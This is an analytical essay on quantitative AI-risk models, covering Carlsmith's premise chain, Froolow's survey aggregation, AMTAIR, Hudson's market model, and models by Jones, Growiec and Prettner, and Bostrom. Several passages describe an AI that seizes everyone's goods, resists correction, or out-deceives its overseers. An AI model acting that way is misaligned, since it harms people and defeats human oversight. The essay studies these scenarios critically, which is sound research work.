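The slider still shows a disagreement that Carlsmith's chain leaves hidden. Martin and colleagues point to a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, remained more sceptical of AI risk than specialists even though the two groups agreed on many predictions about AI. They suspect that the superforecasters distrust this kind of argument in general. Two people could both accept the 40 percent and the 0.1 percent above but weight them differently. With an ordinary average, a weight of 3 on the Carlsmith-based model gives 30 percent,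 while a weight of one third gives 10 percent. The model shows them that they disagree about how far to trust a detailed argument, but it doesn't help them settle that disagreement.

### Two figures for the same reviewers

The post reports a median of 9.15 percent among the reviewers. It later concludes from the curve of simulated answers that there is a 50 percent probability that an expert would put the risk below 1 percent, but it does not explain how both can be true.

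The most likely explanation is that neither figure is the median of the reviewers' own results. For the ten reviewers who completed Carlsmith's chain, that median is 2.9 percent. Multiplying the median answers to the six premises gives about 10 percent, so the 9.15 percent is probably a product of medians. It is the result for a hypothetical reviewer who gives the median answer to every premise. Most of the real reviewers gave at least one answer well below the median, and one low answer is enough to bring down the product.

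The program draws the six answers independently, so a simulated expert on the curve can have one reviewer's opinion of alignment and another's opinion of disempowerment. Extreme answers like Thorstad's two therefore turn up in different simulated experts, which gives more of them a tiny product and lowers the median. Only three of the ten actual reviewers had a product below 1 percent. The post does not give enough detail to confirm that this effect accounts for the whole gap.

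Fitting a bell curve to the logits adds another distortion. Thorstad's estimate of 0.1 percent for the alignment premise more than doubles their spread. Because the curve is symmetric, it also stretches upwards, so about a tenth of the simulated experts would put that premise above 97 percent, although no reviewer went above 80 percent.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about later AI risk models, raises a related doubt. It notes that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, and cites older research in which narrow questions produced better estimates. But it is unclear whether better answers to narrow questions also improve a model's final estimate. Combining the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers premise by premise gives a figure more than three times the median of their overall estimates.

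### The claim that uncertainty lowers the risk

A health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow had already used random draws of this sort to argue that the risk was much lower than people thought. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund whose own central estimate was 15 percent. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. They also distinguished between an AI system escaping control and people deliberately using one to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent, while the average answer to a direct question about the overall risk was 23.2 percent.

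Froolow then used a spreadsheet to create 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiplying the answers. About half of the forecasts put the risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent put it at 50 percent or more. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Very low values pull a geometric mean down much further than high values pull it up.

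The arithmetic behind the low forecasts is sound. One answer of 10 percent cuts the product to a tenth, and even an answer of 100 percent to another question cannot restore it. Froolow concludes that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, and that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think. But Froolow also reports that the ordinary mean of the forecasts is perhaps 15 percent, close to the Future Fund's starting estimate.

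The ordinary mean is the one that matters for a decision. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, and an analyst thinks the probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance and independently of the other. The product is then 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half the time and 0.81 a quarter of the time. Its median is 0.09, but its mean is

0.25 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.25.

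This can be pictured as four bags of 100 balls that contain 1, 9, 9 and 81 red balls. If someone picks a bag at random and draws one ball, the chance that it is red is 25 percent, because 100 of the 400 balls are red, even though three of the four bags have fewer than ten red balls. The analyst would have reached the same 25 percent by giving each failure a probability of 0.5 and ignoring the uncertainty.

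Suppose instead that survival requires two successes, with the same uncertainty about each. The probability of survival has a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0.09, so the probability of catastrophe has a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.91.

| | Mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs two failures, each with probability 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Catastrophe needs two failures, each 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
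| Survival needs two successes, each with probability 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Survival needs two successes, each 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first case and raises it in the second, but leaves the mean unchanged in both. Martin and colleagues show the same effect in their model. They start from Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate and widen the distribution around each of his answers. The median risk falls to about 0.75 percent, while the mean barely moves. The mean declines slightly because they hold the median of each input constant, and the decline disappears if they hold the mean of each input constant instead.

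The mistake could reverse a decision. Ann, from the earlier example, prefers delay if the risk of proceeding is above 3.9 percent. The expected values of both her options are linear in that risk, so if she is unsure of it, she can use the mean and get the right answer. If she took the risk from Froolow's survey, the mean would lead her to delay, but the 1.6 percent would lead her to proceed.

### When the factors move together

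Correlation between the two probabilities changes the mean of their product. If the two failures in the example always have the same probability, the product is either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. In general, the mean of a product of two factors equals the product of their means plus their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. In the example, this sum is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

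This matters in practice because Carlsmith's reviewers who gave a high answer to one premise often gave high answers to others. Multiplying each reviewer's answers together and then averaging the ten results gives 10.2 percent. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives only 5.6 percent (counting the one missing answer as 100 percent). Drawing the answers independently would also produce a mean of 5.6 percent, nearly halving the average risk. For someone who does not know which reviewer to believe, 10.2 percent is the better summary.

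Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The essay gives the example that AGI might come from simulating a human brain, which might also make alignment easier. Whether and how AGI arrives would then affect the answer about alignment, and a spreadsheet that samples the two separately would leave out the connection. The 2023 model also treats the premises as independent, though Martin and colleagues say they probably are not.

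### What the spread is good for

Froolow's recommendation to find out whether the risk is high or low does not depend on the 1.6 percent. In the example with two failures, the mean risk is 0.25, and Ann's best option is delay, with an expected value of 0.858. If she could first learn through research whether the risk was 0.01, 0.09 or 0.81, she would proceed at 0.01 and delay at 0.09 or 0.81. Her expected value would rise to 0.861, so the information would be worth about 0.4 percent of a good future. If there were no spread in the possible risks, the information would be worth nothing.

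This reasoning requires research that can reveal which figure is right. Froolow's low-risk and high-risk "worlds" are combinations of survey answers, and nobody knows whether the real world matches one of them. Still, the survey suggests studying whether a misaligned system that had gained some power would go on to disempower humanity. Respondents overall put the probability at 57 percent, while the self-described experts put it at 76 percent. That question accounted for nearly all of the difference between the experts' overall estimate and everyone else's.

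Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which applied it successfully to the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem likely, yet nobody has detected any. The usual calculation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying several very uncertain factors. Froolow repeats an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising, because there was a 50 percent chance that none were created.

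The Fermi question is how likely the number of other civilisations is to be below one. The answer depends on how much of the distribution lies below one, and wider uncertainty about the factors can put more of it there. A few scenarios with billions of civilisations raise the mean without making an empty galaxy any less likely. With AI, the quantity being estimated is already the probability of the event people care about, so its mean is the overall risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 80 percent or zero, the overall risk is 40 percent. A decision-maker cannot discard the 80 percent case as an outlier, because it accounts for all of the overall risk.

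### What users found in the premises

In a comment under the post, the organiser of a workshop on the model says that fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, tried to answer the questions themselves and had trouble before they got to the numbers.

Participants thought the $1 trillion damage figure in Carlsmith's fourth premise was a poor fit for takeovers that happen through manipulation and economic pressure, or because people willingly give power to a system that appears aligned. They were also unsure whether money spent on defence should count as damage.

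The premise about alignment merged several scenarios. Even when alignment is hard and some developers deploy misaligned systems, more careful developers can have aligned ones that help with defence. Anyone answering the later questions therefore has to consider worlds where there are aligned defenders, where an early accident has prompted a strong response, where a system takes over too quickly for any response, and where every system is misaligned but the takeover is slow. They must estimate the chance of large-scale damage in each and combine the estimates in their head. Several participants wanted to split the premise into one about whether anyone builds misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones.

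Participants also discussed how researchers use similar terms differently. Some define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, while "AGI" often means passing a set of tests, and neither matches Carlsmith's definition of APS systems. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI. Matthew Barnett expects AGI first, then APS systems, then transformative AI. Users therefore cannot simply enter a published AGI forecast into the slider for Carlsmith's first premise. Participants also found "advanced capability" too vague and suggested separate questions about skills such as hacking and propaganda.

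They recommended raising the outside view's weight from its default to equal that of the Carlsmith-based model. One of their reasons was that investors in financial markets did not seem to expect transformative AI soon.

Commenters also discussed whether the 2023 model would satisfy the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked for a mathematical model of AI risk. One reader predicted that it would not, because it collects experts' opinions, while an economist would want to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves, and how each would react to the others. Someone replied that it makes sense to ask experts about political questions, since nobody has an equation for the chance of a war over Taiwan and analysts rely on war games and expert judgment.

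### Extracting models from text

Writing down even one argument in this form takes a lot of work. The master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes AMTAIR, software that uses language models to do this work. It produces a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain claim has a table showing how its probability depends on the claims that feed into it.

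The software first uses a language model to identify the claims in a text and which ones influence which, and to write them as an indented outline. A person can check this outline before any numbers are added. The software then lists the probabilities that the network needs, and a language model looks for them in the text. A claim that depends on three others, each true or false, needs a probability for each of the eight combinations. Few authors supply that many, so the language model also has to interpret words such as "likely", and a default rule fills the remaining gaps.

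Meyer applied the software to Carlsmith's report and says it took minutes, where a person might need days. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. One appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, reports scores of about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, for recovering the structure of well-organised arguments, and extracted probabilities within 15 percentage points of experts' estimates in 70 percent of cases. It does not say how many texts or experts these figures cover. The main chapter on the software, *AMTAIR*, leaves comprehensive validation to future work and describes what tests "would likely" show. The scores are therefore best read as rough early impressions.

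One example in that chapter also shows how an error could go unnoticed. It estimates that mandatory safety certification would reduce Carlsmith's 5 percent risk to about 1.2 percent. The estimate starts from a 70 percent chance that developers deploy misaligned systems. The chapter attributes this figure to Carlsmith, but it is not one of the six probabilities in his chain. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on the assumption that certification would be 80 to 90 percent effective.

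In one test, two people with experience in formal logic separately mapped the causal links in a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how existing AI could add to existential risk, for example through arms races or by helping repressive governments. They agreed on about 85 percent of the main links. Their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, partly because the paper uses phrases such as "may intensify cyber warfare", which a reader could reasonably put anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Each person needed four to six hours, while the software reportedly took less than two minutes. However, *Bucknall Case Study*, the appendix on this test, only predicts how accurate the software would be.

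People may also disagree about a model's structure. *The Validation Frontier* gives two possible readings of a short passage saying that advanced AI systems will probably seek resources and try to preserve themselves, and that this could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One reader draws a single chain from advanced AI through these goals to catastrophe. Another draws resource-seeking, self-preservation and a failure of alignment as three separate contributors to catastrophe. Both readings are reasonable, but only the second lets a safety researcher examine what happens if alignment succeeds, because the first doesn't include alignment as a factor.

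In *Discussion*, Meyer proposes handling correlated premises by adding their common causes to the network. The culture of AI research, for instance, might affect both how fast capabilities advance and how much companies invest in safety. This would address the independence problem in Froolow's spreadsheet and the 2023 model, but someone would have to identify the common causes, which authors often leave unstated, and estimate their effects. Meyer also lists as future work testing whether different extractions of the same text lead to different policy conclusions.

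## Economists' models of AI takeover and of growth against extinction risk

Carlsmith's chain and the models built on it mostly organise people's opinions, whereas Tyler Cowen wanted a model of the process itself. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him from a 2023 podcast, where he said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world and concluded that in about 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". He said that with COVID and climate change, anyone can look at the models, judge them and check them against data. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thinks people worried about AI are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

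One person responded with a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. According to that person, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not evidence. Another commenter called all such modelling a "pretense of knowledge", arguing that nobody knows whether the technology will lead to AGI or what an AGI would want.

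Another reply was that some true claims have no natural mathematical model. Suppose someone had warned ten million years ago that the descendants of an African ape might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. No trend line would have shown apes killing more sloths each year. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed an ape in a fight. The person giving the warning would have needed a speculative story in which apes invent weapons. This reply seems right as an answer to the demand for data, but Cowen also asked to see the assumptions, which even a speculative story has.

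Cowen argued separately that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that society should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander objects in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that ignorance is no reason to expect safety. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

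Cowen's "not a single model" was a slight exaggeration even in 2023, since Leopold Aschenbrenner had in 2020 written a formal model of economic growth and existential risk in general. The literature has grown considerably since. For example, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) studies when faster progress lowers total risk by shortening the time spent at dangerous stages of technology.

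### A market in which one consumer can kill the others

In 2024 Rubi Hudson, who works on the theory of AI safety, answered Cowen with a model that most economists would recognise. It starts with a textbook market with no production. Each consumer owns some goods, wants more of every good, and trades at the going prices to get the best bundle they can afford. The market is in equilibrium when the total amount of each good that people want at those prices equals the amount that exists.

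In Hudson's model, one consumer is a superintelligent AI system that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity and 100 of steel, and the AI system owns 30 of the electricity and 10 of the steel. Trade may improve its bundle, but the other consumers will keep something, while seizure gives it everything. Because it wants more of every good, seizure is always at least as good for it as trade. The two are equal only if it would get everything anyway, which could include the land and air that people need to live. Hudson proves that an equilibrium in which the AI system kills everyone always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for it.

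This result follows from the AI's power to seize everything, with certainty and at no cost, and depends very little on prices or trade. A human consumer with the same preferences and power would also seize everything, and Hudson admits that adding this option feels almost like cheating.

The result can change if seizure might fail. Suppose trade would give the AI system 60 percent as much utility as owning everything, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It would then attempt a seizure only if the chance of success were above 60 percent. One commenter also pointed out that living people can make things the AI system wants, so it might do better by trading with them, at least until machines can do the same work more cheaply.

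The model is more useful for sorting objections than for estimating a risk. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say which part of the set-up is wrong:

- They may deny the power, perhaps because rival AI systems will keep one another in check. Hudson replies that if each of them wanted to take what humans own, they would probably find a way to cooperate and split it.
- They may deny the goals, because developers will choose ones that rule out killing. Hudson replies that nobody has yet specified such a goal or knows how to instil it. An AI system with modest, easily satisfied goals might be safe, but systems without such limits could outcompete it.
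- They may deny the agency. Hudson agreed that the language models of 2024 were not well described as maximising anything, but expected companies to build agents because agents perform better.

Hudson also derives a policy from each answer. People who rely on AI systems being too weak should want safeguards that keep them weak. People who think safe goals are easy to find should accept a rule that developers must demonstrate them, since they should expect developers to meet it easily.

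The dispute about power would benefit from a separate model. Another reply to Cowen noted that self-improvement does not always produce runaway growth. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover the ore. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, can also repeatedly recompile itself into a more efficient version, but nobody expects this to produce runaway growth. The two cases differ in how much each round of improvement adds to the next, which Hudson's model leaves out.

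### How much risk is growth worth?

Hudson's model includes no benefits from AI for humans to weigh against the danger. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, does include them. The paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, describes a society that can run an advanced AI technology for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a small chance of killing everyone.

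To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. He uses a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, another year of AI costs 6 percent of consumption (1 percent × 6) and adds 10 percent, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

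At the 1 percent risk, society should still stop eventually. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. Once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected harm from another year of AI equals the benefit. When this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses value. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total can never pass a ceiling.

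| Curvature | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

A simplified case, not taken from Jones, shows why the curvature of utility matters so much. Suppose society faces a single gamble in which either everyone dies, which has a value of 0, or consumption rises immediately and permanently. Life today is worth 6 units of utility, today's consumption is 1, and a small increase in consumption from that level adds an equal amount of utility. Logarithmic utility is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption, and utility with a curvature of 2 is 7 − 1/c. The gamble is worth taking if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 6/u, where u is the utility of the richer life.

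| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 55 times today's | 40% | 14% |
| Unlimited | anything below 100% | 14% |

For a doubling of consumption, the two columns nearly agree. They come apart at levels of wealth that nobody has experienced. With a curvature of 2, the ceiling is 7 and people already have 6, so even unlimited wealth is worth a risk of only one in seven. (The 40 percent for a 55-fold rise is higher than Jones's 33 percent because it is the break-even point, whereas his society stops where it gains most.)

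These cutoffs are versions of Aaronson's "Faust parameter", as a reader remarks in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*. They also show what can determine c, the cost of waiting in Ann's equation. In the simplified case, if stopping AI removes all of its risk, c is 40 percent or 14 percent depending only on curvature. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast about AI and still want opposite policies because they value great wealth differently, and neither would be likely to mention curvature in an argument about AI.

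### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start, and compares AI with an economy that grows by 2 percent a year without it. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 percent with a curvature of 2 and 1.9 percent with a curvature of 3. If AI instead made consumption infinite at once, the figures would be 93, 7.1 and 2.6 percent. The 7.1 percent is half the 14 percent in the simplified case because ordinary growth would close half the gap to the ceiling on utility without AI.

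The acceptable extinction risk changes sharply if AI also reduces deaths from disease. In Jones's model, people discount future years by 1 percent a year for impatience and 1 percent for the chance of dying, so a constant good life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present wellbeing. If AI halves the ordinary death rate, the total discount falls to 1.5 percent and that life is worth 1/0.015 = 67 years. This gain justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction even if nobody gets richer. With 10 percent growth as well, the cutoff is 29 percent for a curvature of 2 and 26.5 percent for a curvature of 3. Jones (2025) illustrates the intuition in a set of slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

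Giving the distant future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. It lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. That figure is so high partly because the birth rate is kept fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and the future is not discounted. Doubling the length of life then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

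This part of the model assumes that extinction is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. For Jones's planner, the certain death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse, and that accounting for this view could lower the cutoffs. The reader who noticed the link to Aaronson's parameter was responding to a paper that another commenter dismissed more bluntly. That commenter said the paper left out the real arguments against extinction and so overvalued options that risk it.

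The model also offers only two options, using AI now or never using it. If the risk falls while researchers work on safety, a cutoff of 29 percent does not mean that society should accept a 25 percent risk today. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk cannot go any lower, and only then apply calculations like his. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* added pauses to the model. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code had found local optima rather than the best overall answers, and new code reveals cases where some pause is optimal. Nick Bostrom has since built a model around the choice of a launch date.

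Society also has no single planner. The blogger harsimony, in *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". People would accept different levels of risk. In the simplified case with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the average has a utility of 5 and would accept a 29 percent risk for unlimited wealth, twice what the average person would accept. Jones likewise concludes that poor countries and low-income Americans would accept more risk, because they have more to gain from growth.

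### Takeover as the price of explosive growth

Jones's extinction either happens at the start or never. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for AI systems that turn dangerous later. Their scenario tree has four questions. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people? Does it take over the main decisions? Are its goals misaligned from the start? If not, does it resist correction when its goals later prove wrong? With p₁ to p₄ as the probabilities of a yes at each step,

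p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the result is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner get almost the same total, 20 percent, for a world where transformative AI is certain, takeover and initial misalignment each have a 30 percent chance, and resistance to correction has a 50 percent chance. Despite their similar risks, the two worlds are not equally attractive, because they differ in how likely they are to bring great wealth.

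In this model, explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner reason that if people keep making the important decisions, they will slow everything else down. Their planner chooses between 1.75 percent growth under human control and, in the main example, 30 percent growth under AI control. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with logarithmic utility and about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner in the main example accepts a takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later.

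Human control might reduce growth by less than assumed here. If supervised AI could deliver 10 percent growth, there would be less to gain from a takeover, so the planner would be even more cautious and the 0.28 percent limit would fall to about 0.1 percent.

A less visible premise, the value of being alive today, has the opposite effect. With a curvature of 2, Jones would accept a risk of several percent, thousands of times more than Growiec and Prettner, and most of this gap comes from the different values they assume. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be about $1.20 a year. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For the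 same American, 430 years of consumption is $24 million, more than twice what American agencies use for a whole life.

If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else in Growiec and Prettner's main example stays the same, the acceptable risk is about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. They vary curvature, growth and the discount rate, and describe their conclusions as robust, but their tables do not vary this minimum, which changes the acceptable risk by a factor of more than 50.

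In their model, the curvature of utility also determines whether patience raises or lowers the acceptable risk. With 30 percent growth and logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 45 to 88 percent, because growth keeps adding value far into the future and a patient planner gives that value more weight. With a curvature of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Utility then has a ceiling, which ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to anyway, so a patient planner would be risking a long future for little gain from faster growth.

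Nobody knows which curvature is right for this decision. Economists estimate it from the choices of individuals, such as how they spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner warn that these estimates may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and call the area "uncharted territory". They add that a few political leaders or company heads may end up making the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

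### How much to spend on safety

Growiec and Prettner also ask what a planner would pay to make transformative AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, cutting consumption to one eighth sets people back only about seven years. But the payment would come from the wealth that follows a takeover, whereas safety research has to be done beforehand. The figure is also the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which no one can currently provide. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current underinvestment in safety is "colossal". They may be right, but showing it requires an estimate of how much risk the money would remove.

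In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

In the main version of Jones's model, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If only the interests of people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best share rises to 29.5 percent if a future generation as large as the present one also counts.

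The result depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones gives a rough test for whether any spending is worthwhile. People would pay about 60 percent of a year's GDP to remove the avoidable half of the risk, and multiplying this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the ten years gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be nothing. Jones assumes the effectiveness figure, which no one has measured. A critic who thinks more money would mostly fund useless research, or research that also speeds up dangerous AI, can reject his conclusion without disputing the value of life or the size of the risk.

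To account for the uncertainty, Jones runs 10 million Monte Carlo simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. But each run finds the best share for a planner who knows the true inputs, and a real planner has to choose a single share without knowing them. With Jones's ranges and a fixed period of ten years, the share with the highest expected utility is about 12 percent, so a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless is a poor reason to spend nothing.

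### Can recognising the danger weaken the motive to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who come to believe in extinction risk will become more impatient and less willing to invest in preventing it. In their model, everyone faces a constant yearly chance m of dying individually and a constant yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person treats the two alike, since either one ends their life. Someone who cares about their descendants does not, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If the population is stable, such a person values the future at

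u(c₀) + (1 − M)u(c₁) + (1 − M)²u(c₂) + …

where u(cₜ) is the utility of consumption in year t. The extinction risk acts as a discount rate. At 0.1 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps 95 percent of its value. At 1 percent a year, it keeps 61 percent. A project that protects people decades from now is therefore worth less to those who expect an early end.

Whether this weakens the case for prevention depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that each year of human survival has a value of 1 and the yearly risk of extinction is a constant M, so that the whole future is worth 1/M. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the future is worth 100 years, and a measure that permanently cuts the risk by a tenth adds 11 years. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the future is worth 1,000 years, and the same measure adds 111 years. The paradox holds in this case, because the same proportional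 cut in risk adds less value in the more dangerous world.

If the measure works for only one year, the two effects cancel. Cutting that year's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a year in both worlds, because the more dangerous world has ten times the risk but only a tenth of the future to protect.

The paradox disappears if the danger comes only once. Removing a single 10 percent risk is worth ten times as much as removing a single 1 percent risk, because the future beyond it is the same. Jones's spending model assumes a one-time risk, and the best share of GDP to spend on reducing it rises from 8.3 percent for a 0.5 percent risk to 15.8 percent for a 1 percent risk and 23.2 percent for a 2 percent risk. So someone who expects AI to be dangerous only during a transition should want to spend more as their estimate of the danger rises, while someone who expects the danger to continue for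 as long as powerful AI exists may not.

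## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's models, society either uses a dangerous AI technology or gives it up. Society could also wait for the technology to become safer, as Ann wanted to, but it would have to decide how long to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates which launch date would maximize people's life expectancy, and in later versions he also accounts for their quality of life. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom declines to define it more precisely because he thinks his argument doesn't depend on the details.

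In this paper, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His earlier papers emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but he leaves the impersonal standard, which counts those people too, for later work.

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He prefers this to some writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die each day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

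### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the model, the only options are to launch superintelligence or go without it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. A launch with a failure risk of x therefore gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent.

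The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − q₀m₁ / (q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the hazard rates of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. A hazard rate is the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

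If a permanent halt removes all the risk, the limit is also the value of c in Ann's equation. She put c at 2 percent for a short delay, while it is 97 percent for a permanent halt under Bostrom's basic figures.

The limit depends on how many years success adds and who gets them. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, Bostrom's limit falls to 33 percent. Some readers also doubted the model's assumption that everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6 years, and the limit would be 25 percent.

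Failure in this model means human extinction. Carlsmith's chain also counts a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe, so his 5 percent needs adjusting before it can be used in Bostrom's formula. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher risk of misalignment.

### How long to wait

The next version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, then after t years it is P = p₀e^(−rt). (This r is a yearly rate, unlike the r in Ann's equation.) A person's expected remaining years are

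E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P) / m₁.

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see the launch, times the chance that it is safe, times the 1,400 years of life that follow.

To find the best date, compare the gain and loss from waiting slightly longer, at yearly rates. The launch risk falls by rP. Against that, a person has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which costs them a long life only if the launch would have been safe, so the loss is m₀(1 − P). The extra year of ordinary life is worth 1/1,400 of a long one, which is m₁. It is best to launch when these balance:

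rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

People should wait until the yearly fall in launch risk drops to the yearly death rate before launch (m₀) times the chance of a safe launch, minus the yearly death rate after launch (m₁). Solving for P gives the highest risk at which to launch, (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If the risk is already below that level, it is best to launch immediately.

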